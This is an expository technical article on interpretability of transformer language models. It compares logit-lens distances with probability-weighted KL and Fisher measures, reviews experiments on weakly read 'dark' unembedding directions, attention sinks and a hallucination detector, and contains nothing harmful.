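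At the last layer, the guarantees weaken as the singular values of the centred unembedding shrink. If the smallest is 0.01 and two models have a logit distance of 0.1, their KL divergence is at most 0.005 nats, so their predictions are almost indistinguishable. But the bound on the best linear fit still allows a root-mean-square error of 10 between their normalised states. In a model with 768 dimensions, those states have a length of about 28 before $\gamma$ rescales them.

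## The view that weakly read directions carry information the model uses

The later layers of a transformer process an intermediate state through their own matrices, which may respond strongly to directions that the unembedding barely reads. Some researchers therefore think that logit-based readings of intermediate layers miss information the model still uses.

### How later layers use what the unembedding barely reads

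A transformer layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between token positions, and its MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. At position $t$, a head gives every position $s$ up to $t$ a score. A softmax turns the scores into weights $a_{t,s}$ that add up to one, and the head adds a weighted sum to the residual stream:

$$\text{score}_{t,s}\propto (W_Qh_t)\cdot(W_Kh_s),\qquad \text{output}_t=\sum_{s\le t}a_{t,s}\,W_OW_Vh_s$$

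Here $h_s$ is the normalised state at position $s$, and the four matrices belong to the head. The unembedding $W$ appears in neither formula, so $W_K$ may greatly amplify a direction with a tiny singular value in $W$.

Suppose a head gives two earlier tokens equal scores, so each gets half of the head's attention. The first token's state then changes by one unit along a direction whose singular value in the unembedding is 0.1, which moves the logits by a distance of at most 0.1. If the head's matrices turn the same change into a score four points higher, the first token's share of the attention rises from 50 to 98 per cent, and the head copies almost entirely from that token.

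The logit lens can also fail on directions that the unembedding reads strongly. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that a layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits later computation, and that only the last layers have to align with the unembedding. If the unembedding reads that direction strongly but as unrelated tokens, the lens shows misleading words, while a logit distance still registers the difference. The distance misses only content along weakly read directions.

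Finding information in a state does not show that the model uses it. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models whether an image contained a certain object. Simple classifiers trained on the residual stream recovered nearly everything about the scene, including the colours of objects the question did not mention. The logits for "Yes" and "No" contained mainly what could change the answer, such as noise in the image. As the paper notes, such classifiers measure only what information is available. To find out what the later layers rely on, an experimenter has to change a state and run the rest of the model.

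### Spectral filtering in LLaMA 2

Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, ran such experiments on LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Cancedda hypothesised that a model could keep features of the whole text in weakly read directions, where they would hardly disturb the next-token prediction. The paper calls the five per cent of directions with the smallest singular values (256 of 5,120 in the 13B model) dark, by analogy with dark matter. Some MLPs and attention heads have weights that write largely into this band. The model might still not use what they write, since the band could be where it discards useless output.

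The test was to remove parts of the spectrum and watch the loss, which is the average negative log probability that the model gives to the actual next token:

1. Compute the singular directions of the unembedding, sort them from most strongly to most weakly read, and cut them into 20 bands of equal size.
2. For some $k$, form the projection $\Phi_k=V_kV_k^{\top}$, where the columns of $V_k$ are the directions in the first $k$ bands. Multiplying a state by $\Phi_k$ keeps those bands and deletes the rest.
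3. Run the model on a text. At one chosen layer, replace every position's state $h$ with $\Phi_kh$, then let the later layers run as usual.
4. Record the loss, and repeat for every $k$ and every layer.

Cancedda also filtered the output of single MLPs in the same way, and compared each result with the result of deleting the same number of random directions. The text was a sample of 405 English web prompts, totalling 13,268 tokens.

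In the 13B model, adding the dark band back at the end, from $k=19$ to $k=20$, changed the loss a great deal, whereas it should have hardly changed the loss if the band contained only noise. When Cancedda filtered the MLP of layer 3 (counting from zero), the loss stayed high until the last band was added back. Filtering the whole residual stream after that layer also raised the loss significantly, even when the filter removed little. A gentler filter that deleted only what was dark for both the unembedding and the input embedding still did more harm than random deletion up to about layers 20 to 25.

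Most of this damage came from a single token, the special marker that LLaMA 2 puts at the start of every text. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing relevant to copy still has to attend to something, and the heads have learned to attend to this marker. The marker's contribution $W_OW_Vh_0$ is a very short vector for every head, so a head that gives the marker nearly all its attention adds almost nothing to the stream. Tokens with this role are called attention sinks. In the 13B model, the MLP of layer 3 creates the sink by writing a very long, almost entirely dark vector into the marker's residual stream. The vector stays there until the last few layers erase it and write a prediction for the first word.

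Cancedda confirmed the explanation by swapping the filtered component between different texts at the same token position, instead of deleting it. The opening marker has no context before it, so its state is the same in every text, and the swap leaves it intact while scrambling every other position. Under this swap, the last band had no special effect on the loss. Filtering only the marker's state brought back the last band's sharp effect. Cancedda concluded that the main function of the dark directions is to make attention sinks possible.

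Results from filters that spared the dark band supported this. Deleting the quarter of the spectrum just above that band after layer 12 raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. The difference also appeared in generated text. The 13B model continued a passage about bear-watching in Alaska with a tenth of the spectrum filtered out after layer 3. It produced strings of letters and numbers when the filter removed the dark directions, and sensible sentences about grizzlies when the filter spared them.

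Later papers have found sinks in other models. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that uses the first token in the same way, as an approximate "no-op". Cancedda had also noticed that other tokens that attract attention from many positions have unusually large dark components, and suspected that they were additional sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports such tokens in DeepSeek-14B but not in LLaMA-7B-Chat. In DeepSeek-14B, they emerge in the middle layers and align with the first token's direction.

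Cancedda's result does little to undermine logit-based distances. The model uses the dark directions, so an experimenter who deletes them because they barely affect the logits will break the model. But the opening marker's state is the same for every text, so a distance between texts loses nothing by ignoring it. Such distances would miss information the model uses only if dark components also mattered at the other positions, where they vary with the text.

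### Swapping weakly read components away from the first token

Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*. They never altered the first token, so it kept its role as a sink. They used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which both have 4,096 dimensions, and again took the weakest five per cent of directions, 205 in each model.

Kuleshova and colleagues first tested copying, using 128 sequences that each contained 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 again. Language models normally predict the second half almost perfectly, because they can look up what followed each token the first time. The researchers replaced the dark component of each state in four consecutive layers with that of another sequence at the same position, then rescaled the result to its original length.

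Any large enough intervention would impair copying, so the experiment needed a control that did as much general damage. For each group of four layers, Kuleshova and colleagues measured how much the dark swap raised the loss on ordinary Wikipedia text. They then looked for a band in the middle of the spectrum, at least as wide as the dark one, whose swap raised the loss by the same amount, and they matched it to within 0.01. The control band had 205 directions in some layers, but 3,690 in layers 16 to 19 of Qwen, which is most of the space.

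In Qwen, dark swaps starting anywhere from layer 4 to layer 20 reduced copying accuracy to almost zero, while the control left it largely intact. In Llama, accuracy fell less, but still more than under the control. The dark swaps mostly preserved general ability. In most groups of layers, loss on four ordinary text collections stayed close to the original and below that of a much smaller model from the same family. This also explains why Cancedda's swap had shown so little effect, since average loss on ordinary web text depends only partly on looking things up earlier in the text, while the copying task depends on it entirely.

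The second test used real questions. In NQ-Swap and ConflictQA, each question comes with a passage that contradicts what the model learned in training. One passage names Gyanendra of Nepal as the actor who played Crocodile Dundee, and a model that follows it should give that name a higher probability than Paul Hogan. Three further sets contain yes-or-no questions about cities, athletes and celebrities without a passage, so the model can answer only from memory. Natural texts differ in length, so Kuleshova and colleagues shuffled the dark components among the positions of one text instead of exchanging them between texts. The table gives the share of examples in which the model gave the passage's answer a higher probability than the alternative. For the last three sets, it uses the true answer instead of the passage's. The interventions are in layers 20 to 23.

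| Test | Qwen3-8B: unchanged | Control | Dark | Llama-3.1-8B: unchanged | Control | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| ConflictQA | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Cities | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sports | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Celebrities | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The two interventions had opposite effects on Qwen. Shuffling 205 dark directions destroyed most of the model's reliance on the passage but barely affected its memory. Shuffling 2,648 middle directions mainly affected memory, with a drop of 14 to 17 points on the memory questions and at most seven on the passages. A general weakening of the model could not produce both patterns. The dark shuffle also did not push Qwen specifically towards what it remembered. Kuleshova and colleagues scored a plausible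 wrong answer found neither in the passage nor in the model's memory, and its probability rose together with that of the remembered answer.

The Llama results are much weaker evidence. Neither intervention affects its memory, so there is no reversal to explain, and on NQ-Swap it loses about a fifth of its original score, while Qwen loses three quarters. The choice of layers accounts for some of the gap, since in layers 16 to 19 the dark shuffle reduced Llama to 0.54, against 0.88 for the control. But in some early layers the control hurt Llama's use of the passage more than the dark shuffle did. Only two models were tested this way, and the difference between them is unexplained, so we don't know which is typical.

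Another objection is that a shuffled state joins the dark component of one word to the rest of another word's state. This combination never occurs in normal use, and the later layers may fail only because of the mismatch. The control partly addresses this objection, since it also creates mismatched states and changes many more directions. But Kuleshova and colleagues matched the two interventions by their effect on Wikipedia text, which does not guarantee that they produce equally unusual inputs for the mechanism that looks up information in a passage.

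A further experiment brought in no foreign content. Kuleshova and colleagues split each state into its dark component $h_d$ and the remainder $h_\perp$, and changed only the proportions:

$$\hat h=(1+\alpha)\,h_d+(1-\alpha)\,h_\perp$$

They again rescaled the result to the original length. Enlarging the dark component made both models follow the passage more often, and shrinking it had the opposite effect. In Qwen the gain persisted as $\alpha$ grew, whereas in Llama it peaked at about $\alpha = 0.2$ and then declined. Merely damaging the state would be unlikely to increase this behaviour, so the gain is good evidence that the dark component plays a part in how the models use the passage. Shuffling only the 32 weakest directions of Qwen in layers 20 to 23 lowered the NQ-Swap score from 0.88 to 0.76. Shuffling 64 lowered it to 0.63, and shuffling 128 lowered it to 0.37. The effect therefore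 builds up over the whole band and does not depend on a few odd directions at its edge.

How the dark component helps is unknown. Kuleshova and colleagues suspect that it steers attention heads, as in the two-token example above, but they have not traced such a circuit.

### A detector for unfaithful answers

If models use their dark components to read a passage, then the size of those components might reveal whether an answer relies on the passage. Kuleshova and colleagues measure this with what they call the Dark Matter Ratio, the dark component's share of the state's length:

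$$\mathrm{DMR}(h)=\frac{\|h_d\|}{\|h\|}$$

The DarkLens detector subtracts a multiple of this ratio from a second score, which adds up how far each MLP shifts the logit-lens probabilities. Large MLP shifts suggest that the model is drawing on memory. A response with a high final score, averaged over its tokens, is more likely to contain claims that its source does not support.

The evaluation metric was AUROC, the probability that DarkLens ranks a randomly chosen unfaithful answer above a randomly chosen faithful one. Random guessing would score 0.5. On questions from MS MARCO, DarkLens scored 0.77 for Mistral-7B, 0.71 for LLaMA-2-7B and 0.72 for LLaMA-2-13B. On one-sentence news summaries (XSum), it scored 0.65 to 0.71 across six models, the best or joint best result for five of them. On longer news summaries, it scored lower, at 0.58 to 0.66, and other methods beat it on LLaMA-2-7B.

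These scores are modest. On MS MARCO, a simple method that uses only the probability of the generated text reached 0.75, 0.69 and 0.67, so the dark directions add little there to the information already in the output. On XSum, the same method never scored above 0.63. Most of DarkLens's performance comes from the ratio. On MS MARCO the ratio scored as well alone as with the MLP term, though for Llama-3.1-8B on XSum it scored 0.61 alone and 0.65 with the term.

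A more informative comparison replaced the 64 weakest directions with 64 from the middle of the spectrum. The score fell to between 0.50 and 0.57, so the result depends on which directions are used. The signal was strongest at around 80 per cent of the model's depth and dropped near the final layer. Since the ratio measures only length, it can show that a state has a large dark component but not what that component represents.

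### Where concepts lie in the spectrum

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, reached the same directions while testing whether the causal inner product of Park, Choe and Veitch helps carry a concept from one language to another. That inner product beat the ordinary dot product in 50.3 per cent of comparisons, and a version with randomised directions did so in 51.0 per cent, so the real directions gave no advantage. While computing the real directions, however, they noticed that concepts seemed to lie mostly along the weakly read ones.

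They defined 27 concepts by word pairs, such as male and female words or countries and their capitals. For each concept, they averaged the differences between the paired words' final-layer states to get a concept vector. They then added the unembedding's singular directions, from strongest to weakest, until these captured half of the concept vector's squared length. Averaged over 17 models, the directions needed accounted for 93 per cent of the sum of squared singular values, compared with 76 per cent for random vectors.

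Models differed widely around this average. In the two Llama 3.2 models, concept vectors were no further towards the weak end than random ones, and in OLMoE they were closer to the strong end. Acharya and colleagues emphasise another index, which is negative when concepts avoid the strong directions. It was negative in all 17 models, but it is negative for random vectors too. To check whether subtracting paired states had produced the pattern, they repeated the measurement with the weights of trained linear classifiers. For Qwen2.5-3B this gave −0.185, close to the −0.175 for random vectors. Features from sparse autoencoders gave firmer support, particularly in Gemma.

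Differences between unembedding rows showed the opposite pattern. In all four models that Acharya and colleagues tested, the difference between the rows of two paired words lay more towards the strongly read directions than the difference between two random rows did. They suggest that transformers "rotate" meaning into weakly read directions while processing a text and back again for the prediction.

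The algebra of the causal inner product offers a more ordinary explanation. With $C$ again the covariance matrix of the token rows, a concept direction $\Delta$ that matches its row contrast $g$ satisfies $C\Delta=g$, so $\Delta=C^{-1}g$. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ divides the component along each singular direction of the centred unembedding by the square of its singular value, so a direction read ten times more weakly gets a hundred times the weight. Concept vectors would then lean towards the weak directions even if the row contrasts leaned towards the strong ones. On this account, the final layer's large changes along weakly read directions compensate for the weak reading, and their effect shows up in the logits.

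Most of these measurements come from the final layer, so they cannot show that later layers use these directions. Acharya and colleagues ran a more relevant experiment in intermediate layers. They split each concept vector into components along the strongest and weakest tenths of the spectrum, added one component to the states at four depths between 50 and 87 per cent of the way through the model, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss. In Gemma-2-2B and two Llama models the strong component did more damage, as one would expect if the unembedding's reading mattered most. But the weak component still had a large effect, raising perplexity in Llama-3.1-8B by 223 per cent, against 383 per cent for the strong one. In Qwen2.5-3B the weak component did far more damage than the strong one at the highest strength, and in Mistral-7B neither was consistently more damaging. They chose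 which strengths to highlight after seeing the results, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. Even so, the later layers of all five models responded to changes that the unembedding barely reads.

### Why models might keep content away from the output

Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, argues that intermediate content should be hard to read from logits because attention averages over positions. If the averaged vectors already contained next-token predictions, the average would mix predictions from different positions and blur the one the model is building. Combining information in directions that do not bear on the answer is safer.

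Oskin trained nine small GPT-2-style models with 12 layers and 125 million parameters, five of which were usable. Oskin applied the logit lens to the output that each attention and MLP block adds to the residual stream, and measured the angle between the resulting logits and the model's final logits. For attention outputs, the angle was between 75 and 96 degrees at every layer. For MLP outputs, it was about 85 degrees through most of the network and fell to about 55 degrees at the end.

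An output at 90 degrees may produce large logits for other tokens, so this angle does not measure how weakly the unembedding reads a direction. The paper nevertheless sometimes describes the right-angled content as something the unembedding discards. In Oskin's breakdown of the final prediction, different blocks promote different unrelated tokens, and these contributions largely cancel when summed. A logit distance would register each of those outputs in full. The angles are evidence that intermediate content is about something other than the coming answer, which is a problem for anyone who reads the top tokens of a logit lens.

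In a causal experiment, Oskin rotated the value vectors, which attention averages, by 10 degrees towards the directions that the output reads. This raised the loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. At 20 degrees the factor was 84. When each position kept its own rotated vector, without averaging, the factors fell to 1.05 and 1.14, so nearly all the extra damage comes from the averaging, as the argument implies.

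We don't know whether large models behave the same way, and even the small ones can work without this arrangement. Oskin trained more models with a penalty that forced every layer's logits to point towards the final prediction. Six of 15 runs produced usable models with almost normal perplexity (19.5 against 19.2), but their attention and MLP outputs were very large and nearly cancelled each other.

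### Intermediate layers and the last layer

The argument for weakly read directions depends on there being layers left to read them. Take two states at layer $\ell$ that differ by a small $\Delta$ at the last token position. The difference itself survives in the stream to the end, together with whatever the later layers do differently because of it. If $A$ is the matrix that describes this second effect, then, leaving the final normalisation aside,

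$$\text{change in the final logits}\;\approx\;W(I+A)\Delta\;=\;W\Delta+WA\Delta$$

A logit-lens distance measures only $W\Delta$. This is small along a weakly read direction, but $WA\Delta$ need not be, because the later layers can turn $\Delta$ into something that the unembedding reads strongly. For a difference at an earlier position, such as a word in the NQ-Swap passage, the $W\Delta$ term drops out because that state can influence the answer only through attention. This makes it less surprising that states in a passage can carry important content in dark directions.

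The Jacobian lens, from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), is meant to include the missing term. It averages $I+A$, and the corresponding matrices for effects on later positions, over a thousand texts, then applies the averaged matrix $J_\ell$ to a state before the usual normalisation and unembedding. This produces meaningful words in layers where the logit lens output is unreadable, though the readings are still noisy in roughly the first third of the model. A distance built on $J_\ell$ would overlook only the directions that $WJ_\ell$ shrinks, which may differ from those that $W$ shrinks. But the average can miss what a layer does in a particular context, and a linear map cannot capture the sudden switches of attention that a large difference may cause.

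After the last layer, $A$ is zero. Later tokens cannot pick up what the unembedding misses there either, because no layer's attention takes the final hidden state as input. A component that the unembedding does not read at all can affect the prediction only by changing the state's length, and with it the scale of the final normalisation, as certain "entropy neurons" do to regulate confidence. The results of Kuleshova and colleagues therefore give no reason to distrust a logit distance between two final hidden states.

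Weakly read directions still affect the logits. At the last layer, Kuleshova and colleagues found that the dark component made up 58 per cent of the state's length in Llama and 77 per cent in Qwen, compared with about 22 per cent for an evenly spread state. It accounted for 25 per cent of the logit vector's length in Llama and 11 per cent in Qwen. By these figures, a unit of length in the dark band moves the logits roughly a third as far as a unit elsewhere in Llama, and about a tenth as far in Qwen. Swapping dark components in the last four layers raised the loss on ordinary text so much that they left those layers out of their main experiments. They attribute this damage to the dark component's direct effect on the logits.

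## The view that differences should be weighted by token probability

Kuleshova and colleagues saw damage in the last few layers, where hardly any layers remain to amplify the swapped components, so the damage probably comes from how logits become a prediction. The logit distance weights all tokens equally, but a prediction usually depends on a handful of plausible tokens out of tens of thousands. A change that is tiny over the whole vocabulary can still reorder that handful. On this view, a distance should weight tokens by their probability, even at the last layer.

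### Two ways to weight a pair of tokens

Let $\delta=\ell'-\ell$ be the change in the logits and $D$ the squared logit distance. The Aitchison formula already expresses $D$ as a sum over pairs of tokens. Counting each pair once gives

$$D=\frac1V\sum_{s<t}(\delta_s-\delta_t)^2$$

The KL divergence has a similar form when the change is small. The new probability of token $t$ is $p_te^{\delta_t}$ divided by the sum of such terms, and substituting this into the definition gives

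$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')=\log\sum_t p_te^{\delta_t}-\sum_t p_t\delta_t$$

For small $\delta$, the logarithm equals the probability-weighted mean of $\delta$, plus half its probability-weighted variance, plus terms of third order. The mean cancels, which leaves the Fisher term:

$$F=\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}_p(\delta)=\tfrac12\sum_{s<t}p_sp_t(\delta_s-\delta_t)^2$$

The last step holds because a variance is half the average squared difference between two independent draws. $D$ and $F$ are therefore sums of the same squared differences with different weights. The weight of each pair is $1/V$ in $D$ and half the product of the two tokens' probabilities in $F$.

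Xu illustrates the difference with a text that could continue with "cup" or "glass". Suppose each has a probability of one half, and a change raises the logit of "cup" by a small amount $\varepsilon$ and lowers that of "glass" by the same amount. Then $D=2\varepsilon^2$ and $F=\varepsilon^2/2$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the probability of "cup" rises from 50 to 73 per cent. The same change to two tokens with a probability of one in a million each leaves $D$ at $2\varepsilon^2$, but $F$ falls to a millionth of $\varepsilon^2$ and the prediction barely changes.

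The Fisher term is only an approximation. The table again uses the logits (2, 1, 0) and three changes with the same logit distance.

| Second logit vector | $D$ | $F$ | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 0) | 2 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| (1, 2, 0) | 2 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| (2, 0, 1) | 2 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

$F$ identifies the change that matters most, but it is too high in the first row and too low in the second. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) states that, in general, neither quantity bounds the other. The two match closely for small changes. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) nudged the internal states of 11 models and compared the measured KL divergence with the Fisher prediction. Over 99 measurements, their ratio had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

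### Replacing the most weakly read component

Whether the choice of weights matters in a trained model depends on where its plausible tokens differ. Xu tested this on ten models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and the base versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. For each model, Xu used 512 web documents for calibration and another 1,024 to measure the effects.

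Xu sorted the singular directions of the centred unembedding from largest to smallest singular value and divided them into twenty bands of equal size. For each document, Xu replaced the normalised final state's component in one band with the average component over the calibration documents, which removes whatever distinguishes the document along those directions. Xu kept the scale of the final normalisation fixed, so the change could affect the output only through the unembedding.

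For comparison, Xu drew eight random subspaces, each with as many directions as the band, and made the same replacement in each. Xu then rescaled each random change to the length of the band's change in the same document. If the logit distance were a good guide, the change that moved the logits less would also affect the prediction less.

The bottom band showed the opposite pattern. Its squared logit distance was 0.09 to 0.29 times that of the random changes, but its KL divergence was larger in every model, for example 3.5 times as large in Qwen3-8B and 4.1 times as large in Qwen3-1.7B. It changed the most probable token in 25 to 48 per cent of documents, compared with 10 to 29 per cent for the random changes. Accuracy on the actual next token fell by 3 to 20 percentage points, compared with at most 4 for the random changes. The average loss rose by 0.17 to 1.23 nats, which was more than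 under the random changes in every model.

Matching the lengths was necessary because final states vary a lot along the weakest directions. In eight of the ten models, the band's change had 2.8 to 5.6 times the squared length of an unadjusted random change. Without the adjustment, the band's KL divergence was 3.3 to 21 times the random value, but part of that excess came from the larger change. In Llama-3.1-8B, the unadjusted comparison reversed the result for the logits: the band's squared logit distance was 1.19 times the random one.

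The mismatch is confined to the bottom of the spectrum. Xu divided each band's Fisher term by its squared logit distance and compared this ratio with the same ratio for random subspaces. The two were close over most of the spectrum, but the bands' ratio rose steeply in the last few, reaching 12 to 38 times the random value in the bottom band. In the top band it was 0.4 to 2.4 times the random value. The top band still has a large total effect because it moves the logits so far. Removing its component worsened predictions by 0.96 to 1.75 nats in nine of the models, at least as much as removing the bottom band's. The only exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where removing the top band's component worsened predictions by 0.60 nats, compared with 0.79 for the bottom band's. A large singular value is therefore still good evidence that a direction matters, but a direction with a small one may matter too.

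The rise in loss is very uneven across documents. In the median document, the excess loss from the bottom band's change, relative to a random change, ranged from −0.13 to 0.02 nats. The tenth of documents with the largest excess accounted for 63 to 115 per cent of the total, where a figure above 100 means that the remaining documents had a lower total loss than under random changes. The effect on the prediction is more widespread. Per unit of squared logit distance, the bottom band's change produced a larger KL divergence than a random change in 77 to 92 per cent of documents, with a median ratio of 4.9 to 12.1.

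The two findings fit together because the loss depends on a single observed token. If that token is $y$, the change in loss is

$$\Delta\text{loss}=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')+\sum_t p_t\delta_t-\delta_y$$

The last two terms cancel on average if $y$ is drawn from the original prediction, but in any one document they can have either sign. A change that raises the probability of the actual next word lowers the loss, however much it disturbs the prediction. Mudarisov and colleagues found the same distinction in earlier layers, where their Fisher approximation predicted changes in KL divergence well at moderate step sizes, but first-order terms dominated the change in loss on the actual next token.

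Xu repeated the comparison at earlier positions, on code, and on two instruction-tuned models, for a total of 56 combinations. The result held in all but one, Qwen3-8B after eight tokens of code. The models had at most eight billion parameters and the texts at most 128 tokens.

### Why the weakest directions matter

Xu explains that a singular value measures how much logits vary along a direction over the whole vocabulary, most of which is implausible in any given context. If the plausible tokens differ from one another along directions where the other tokens hardly differ, those directions will have small singular values but still determine the prediction.

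To check this, Xu took the two most probable tokens in each document, with token rows $w_1$ and $w_2$, and measured how much of the difference between them lies in the bottom band:

$$\text{contrast share}=\frac{\|P_b(w_1-w_2)\|^2}{\|w_1-w_2\|^2}$$

Here $P_b$ projects onto the band. For a random direction, the expected share is 5 per cent, since the band holds one direction in twenty. For two tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, the share is about 2 per cent, as the band's small singular values imply. For the leading pair, it was 18 to 28 per cent at the 8th and 32nd tokens of web documents.

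Much of this arises because the leading tokens are common. When Xu drew pairs in proportion to how often the models predict them, their share was 7.2 to 10.8 times that of uniform pairs. The share for the actual leading pair was only 1.29 to 1.59 times higher than for these frequency-matched pairs. So the weakest directions mostly separate common tokens in general, and a smaller part of the effect is specific to the candidates in a particular context.

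The contrast share also predicts where the damage occurs. Xu sorted the documents into ten groups by contrast share. In every model, the excess loss was near or below zero in groups with an average share under 5 per cent, and it rose only above that level. Across individual documents, the rank correlation between the share and the band's relative KL divergence ranged from 0.72 to 0.82.

The "cup" and "glass" example shows only part of the effect. Xu split the excess KL divergence into three parts. Probability moving between the two leading tokens accounted for 27 to 51 per cent, movement between that pair and the rest of the vocabulary for 44 to 64 per cent, and movement within the rest for at most 15 per cent. In eight of the ten models, when the bottom band's change replaced the top token, the runner-up took its place less often than it did under random changes.

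Swapping components between documents gives more direct evidence that the band contributes to that choice. Xu paired each document with a donor whose most probable token was the recipient's runner-up, and gave the recipient the donor's bottom-band component. For example, if the recipient's most probable token is "cup" and its runner-up is "glass", the donor's most probable token is "glass". In nine models, the swap closed a median of 15 to 54 per cent of the gap between the two documents' log-odds, beyond what random replacements of equal length achieved. In Qwen3-8B the figure was 13 per cent, with an interval that included zero. The donor's most probable token became the prediction in 48 to 66 per cent of documents, against 22 to 40 per cent under random replacements. These gains were no larger than the contrast share alone would predict, so the band seems to contribute to the choice in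 proportion to its share of the difference.

Randomly chosen donors closed none of the gap on average. This is unsurprising, since the model gives the recipient's two candidates a median probability between one in a million and one in ten thousand in a random document, and there is little reason to expect that document's state to distinguish them.

It is uncertain why training would produce this arrangement. Xu points to theoretical work on simplified models, in which the part of the weights that rules out implausible tokens keeps growing while the part that sets the odds among plausible tokens stays finite. This would put distinctions among plausible tokens at the weak end of the spectrum and the exclusion of implausible tokens at the strong end, but Xu's data do not establish the second part of this prediction.

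### Cutting directions out of the unembedding

Compression offers a practical test. A common way to compress a matrix is to drop the directions with the smallest singular values, which minimises the error in the matrix itself. Xu removed 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the unembedding's directions without retraining, and replaced each missing component with its average over the calibration data.

Dropping the directions with the smallest singular values raised the loss more than dropping random ones, in every model and at every level. When 20 per cent of directions were dropped, the difference was 0.11 to 1.24 nats, even though the logits usually moved less. Xu then ranked the same singular directions by the average Fisher term that removing each would cause over the calibration documents. Dropping the lowest-ranked fifth raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.28 nats less than dropping a random fifth. The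 directions dropped under the two rankings overlapped by at most 27 per cent.

Another method in the same experiment complicates this apparent win for probability weighting. Whitened truncation, adapted from a compression method called SVD-LLM, minimises the squared error in the logits on actual states. It weights all tokens equally but accounts for how much the states vary along each direction. It raised the loss less than the Fisher ranking in eight of the ten models at 5 and 10 per cent, and in nine at 20 per cent. The comparison is uneven, though, because whitened truncation can remove any subspace, while the Fisher ranking had to choose among the singular directions.

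A fairer comparison is to add the Fisher weights to whitened truncation and change nothing else. In the three Llama and Qwen models, this helped only once, in Qwen3-1.7B at 5 per cent. It helped in two, three and four of the seven Pythia models at the three levels. For compression, then, the serious mistake is to rank directions by singular value alone. Once a method accounts for how the states vary, replacing the logit distance with a probability-weighted measure adds little.

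### Temperature connects the two measures

The logit distance and the KL divergence are two ends of one scale. Dividing all logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax makes the prediction more even when $T$ is above one. Let $p_T$ be the softened prediction. A change $\delta$ in the logits becomes $\delta/T$, so its Fisher term is $\mathrm{Var}_{p_T}(\delta)/2T^2$. As $T$ grows, $p_T$ approaches the uniform distribution, under which the variance of $\delta$ is $D/V$. Therefore

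$$T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\mathrm{softmax}(\ell/T)\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(\ell'/T)\bigr)\;\to\;\frac{D}{2V}$$

For the three changes in the table above, the limit is 2/6, or 0.33. The left-hand side is 0.16, 0.42 and 0.15 at a temperature of 1, and 0.33, 0.35 and 0.32 at a temperature of 10. The logit distance in effect measures how much a change would matter if the model had almost no preference among tokens.

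The bottom band lost its outsized effect as the prediction softened, as it should if Xu's explanation is right. At $T=0.5$, the band's KL divergence was 3.6 to 10.4 times the random one's. At $T=8$, it was 0.09 to 0.30 times the random one's, almost exactly the ratio for the squared logit distance. With the temperature unchanged, the excess loss was also smaller in documents where the original prediction was more spread out.

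The limit is much older. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) derived it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* to show that training a student on a teacher's logits is a special case of distillation. They assumed that both sets of logits had a mean of zero. Chen, Wang and Chen (2021) showed in *Exploring the connection between knowledge distillation and logits matching* that the two means need only be equal at the start of training, because the gradient on the logits always averages to zero over the classes.

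Hinton and colleagues also saw that temperature determines how much improbable classes count. At a low temperature, very negative logits have little effect on the student's training. This may help, since the teacher's training barely constrains those logits and they could be mostly noise, but it may also discard useful knowledge. In experiments on handwritten digits, students with at least 300 units in each of two hidden layers did about equally well at every temperature above 8. Students with only 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4, which suggests that ignoring the most negative logits helps when a student is too small to learn everything.

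### A geometry built from the softmax

Probability weighting can do more than rank changes. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, use it to work out what a straight line between two states means and how to edit a state with few side effects. Their starting point is the function

$$A(u)=\log\sum_t e^{w_t\cdot u}$$

which is the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. Its gradient $\phi(u)=\sum_t p_tw_t$ is the average token row, weighted by the current prediction. The KL divergence from state $u$ to state $u'$ is then

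$$\mathrm{KL}(p_u\,\|\,p_{u'})=A(u')-A(u)-\phi(u)\cdot(u'-u)$$

This is a Bregman divergence, the height of $A$ at $u'$ above its tangent plane at $u$. It is zero when $u' = u$ and grows faster where $A$ curves more. The curvature at $u$ is $C_p$, the covariance matrix of the token rows under the current prediction, so for a small step $\Delta$ the divergence is approximately the Fisher term $\tfrac12\Delta^\top C_p\Delta$. The causal inner product of Park, Choe and Veitch uses the same kind of matrix with all tokens weighted equally. All three, along with others, now argue for the probability-weighted version, on the grounds that a logit difference can stay constant while the probabilities change a great deal.

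Weighting by token probability can reverse which of two steps counts as larger. In the three-token unembedding with rows (3, 0.1), (3, −0.1) and (−6, 0), a unit step along the first axis produces 2,700 times the squared logit distance of a unit step along the second when tokens are weighted equally. At the state (1, 0), where the third token is very improbable, the Fisher terms are 0.0025 for the first step and 0.005 for the second. The true KL divergences are 0.0005 and 0.005. The Fisher term overestimates the effect of the first step fivefold but ranks the two steps correctly, whereas the logit distance does not.

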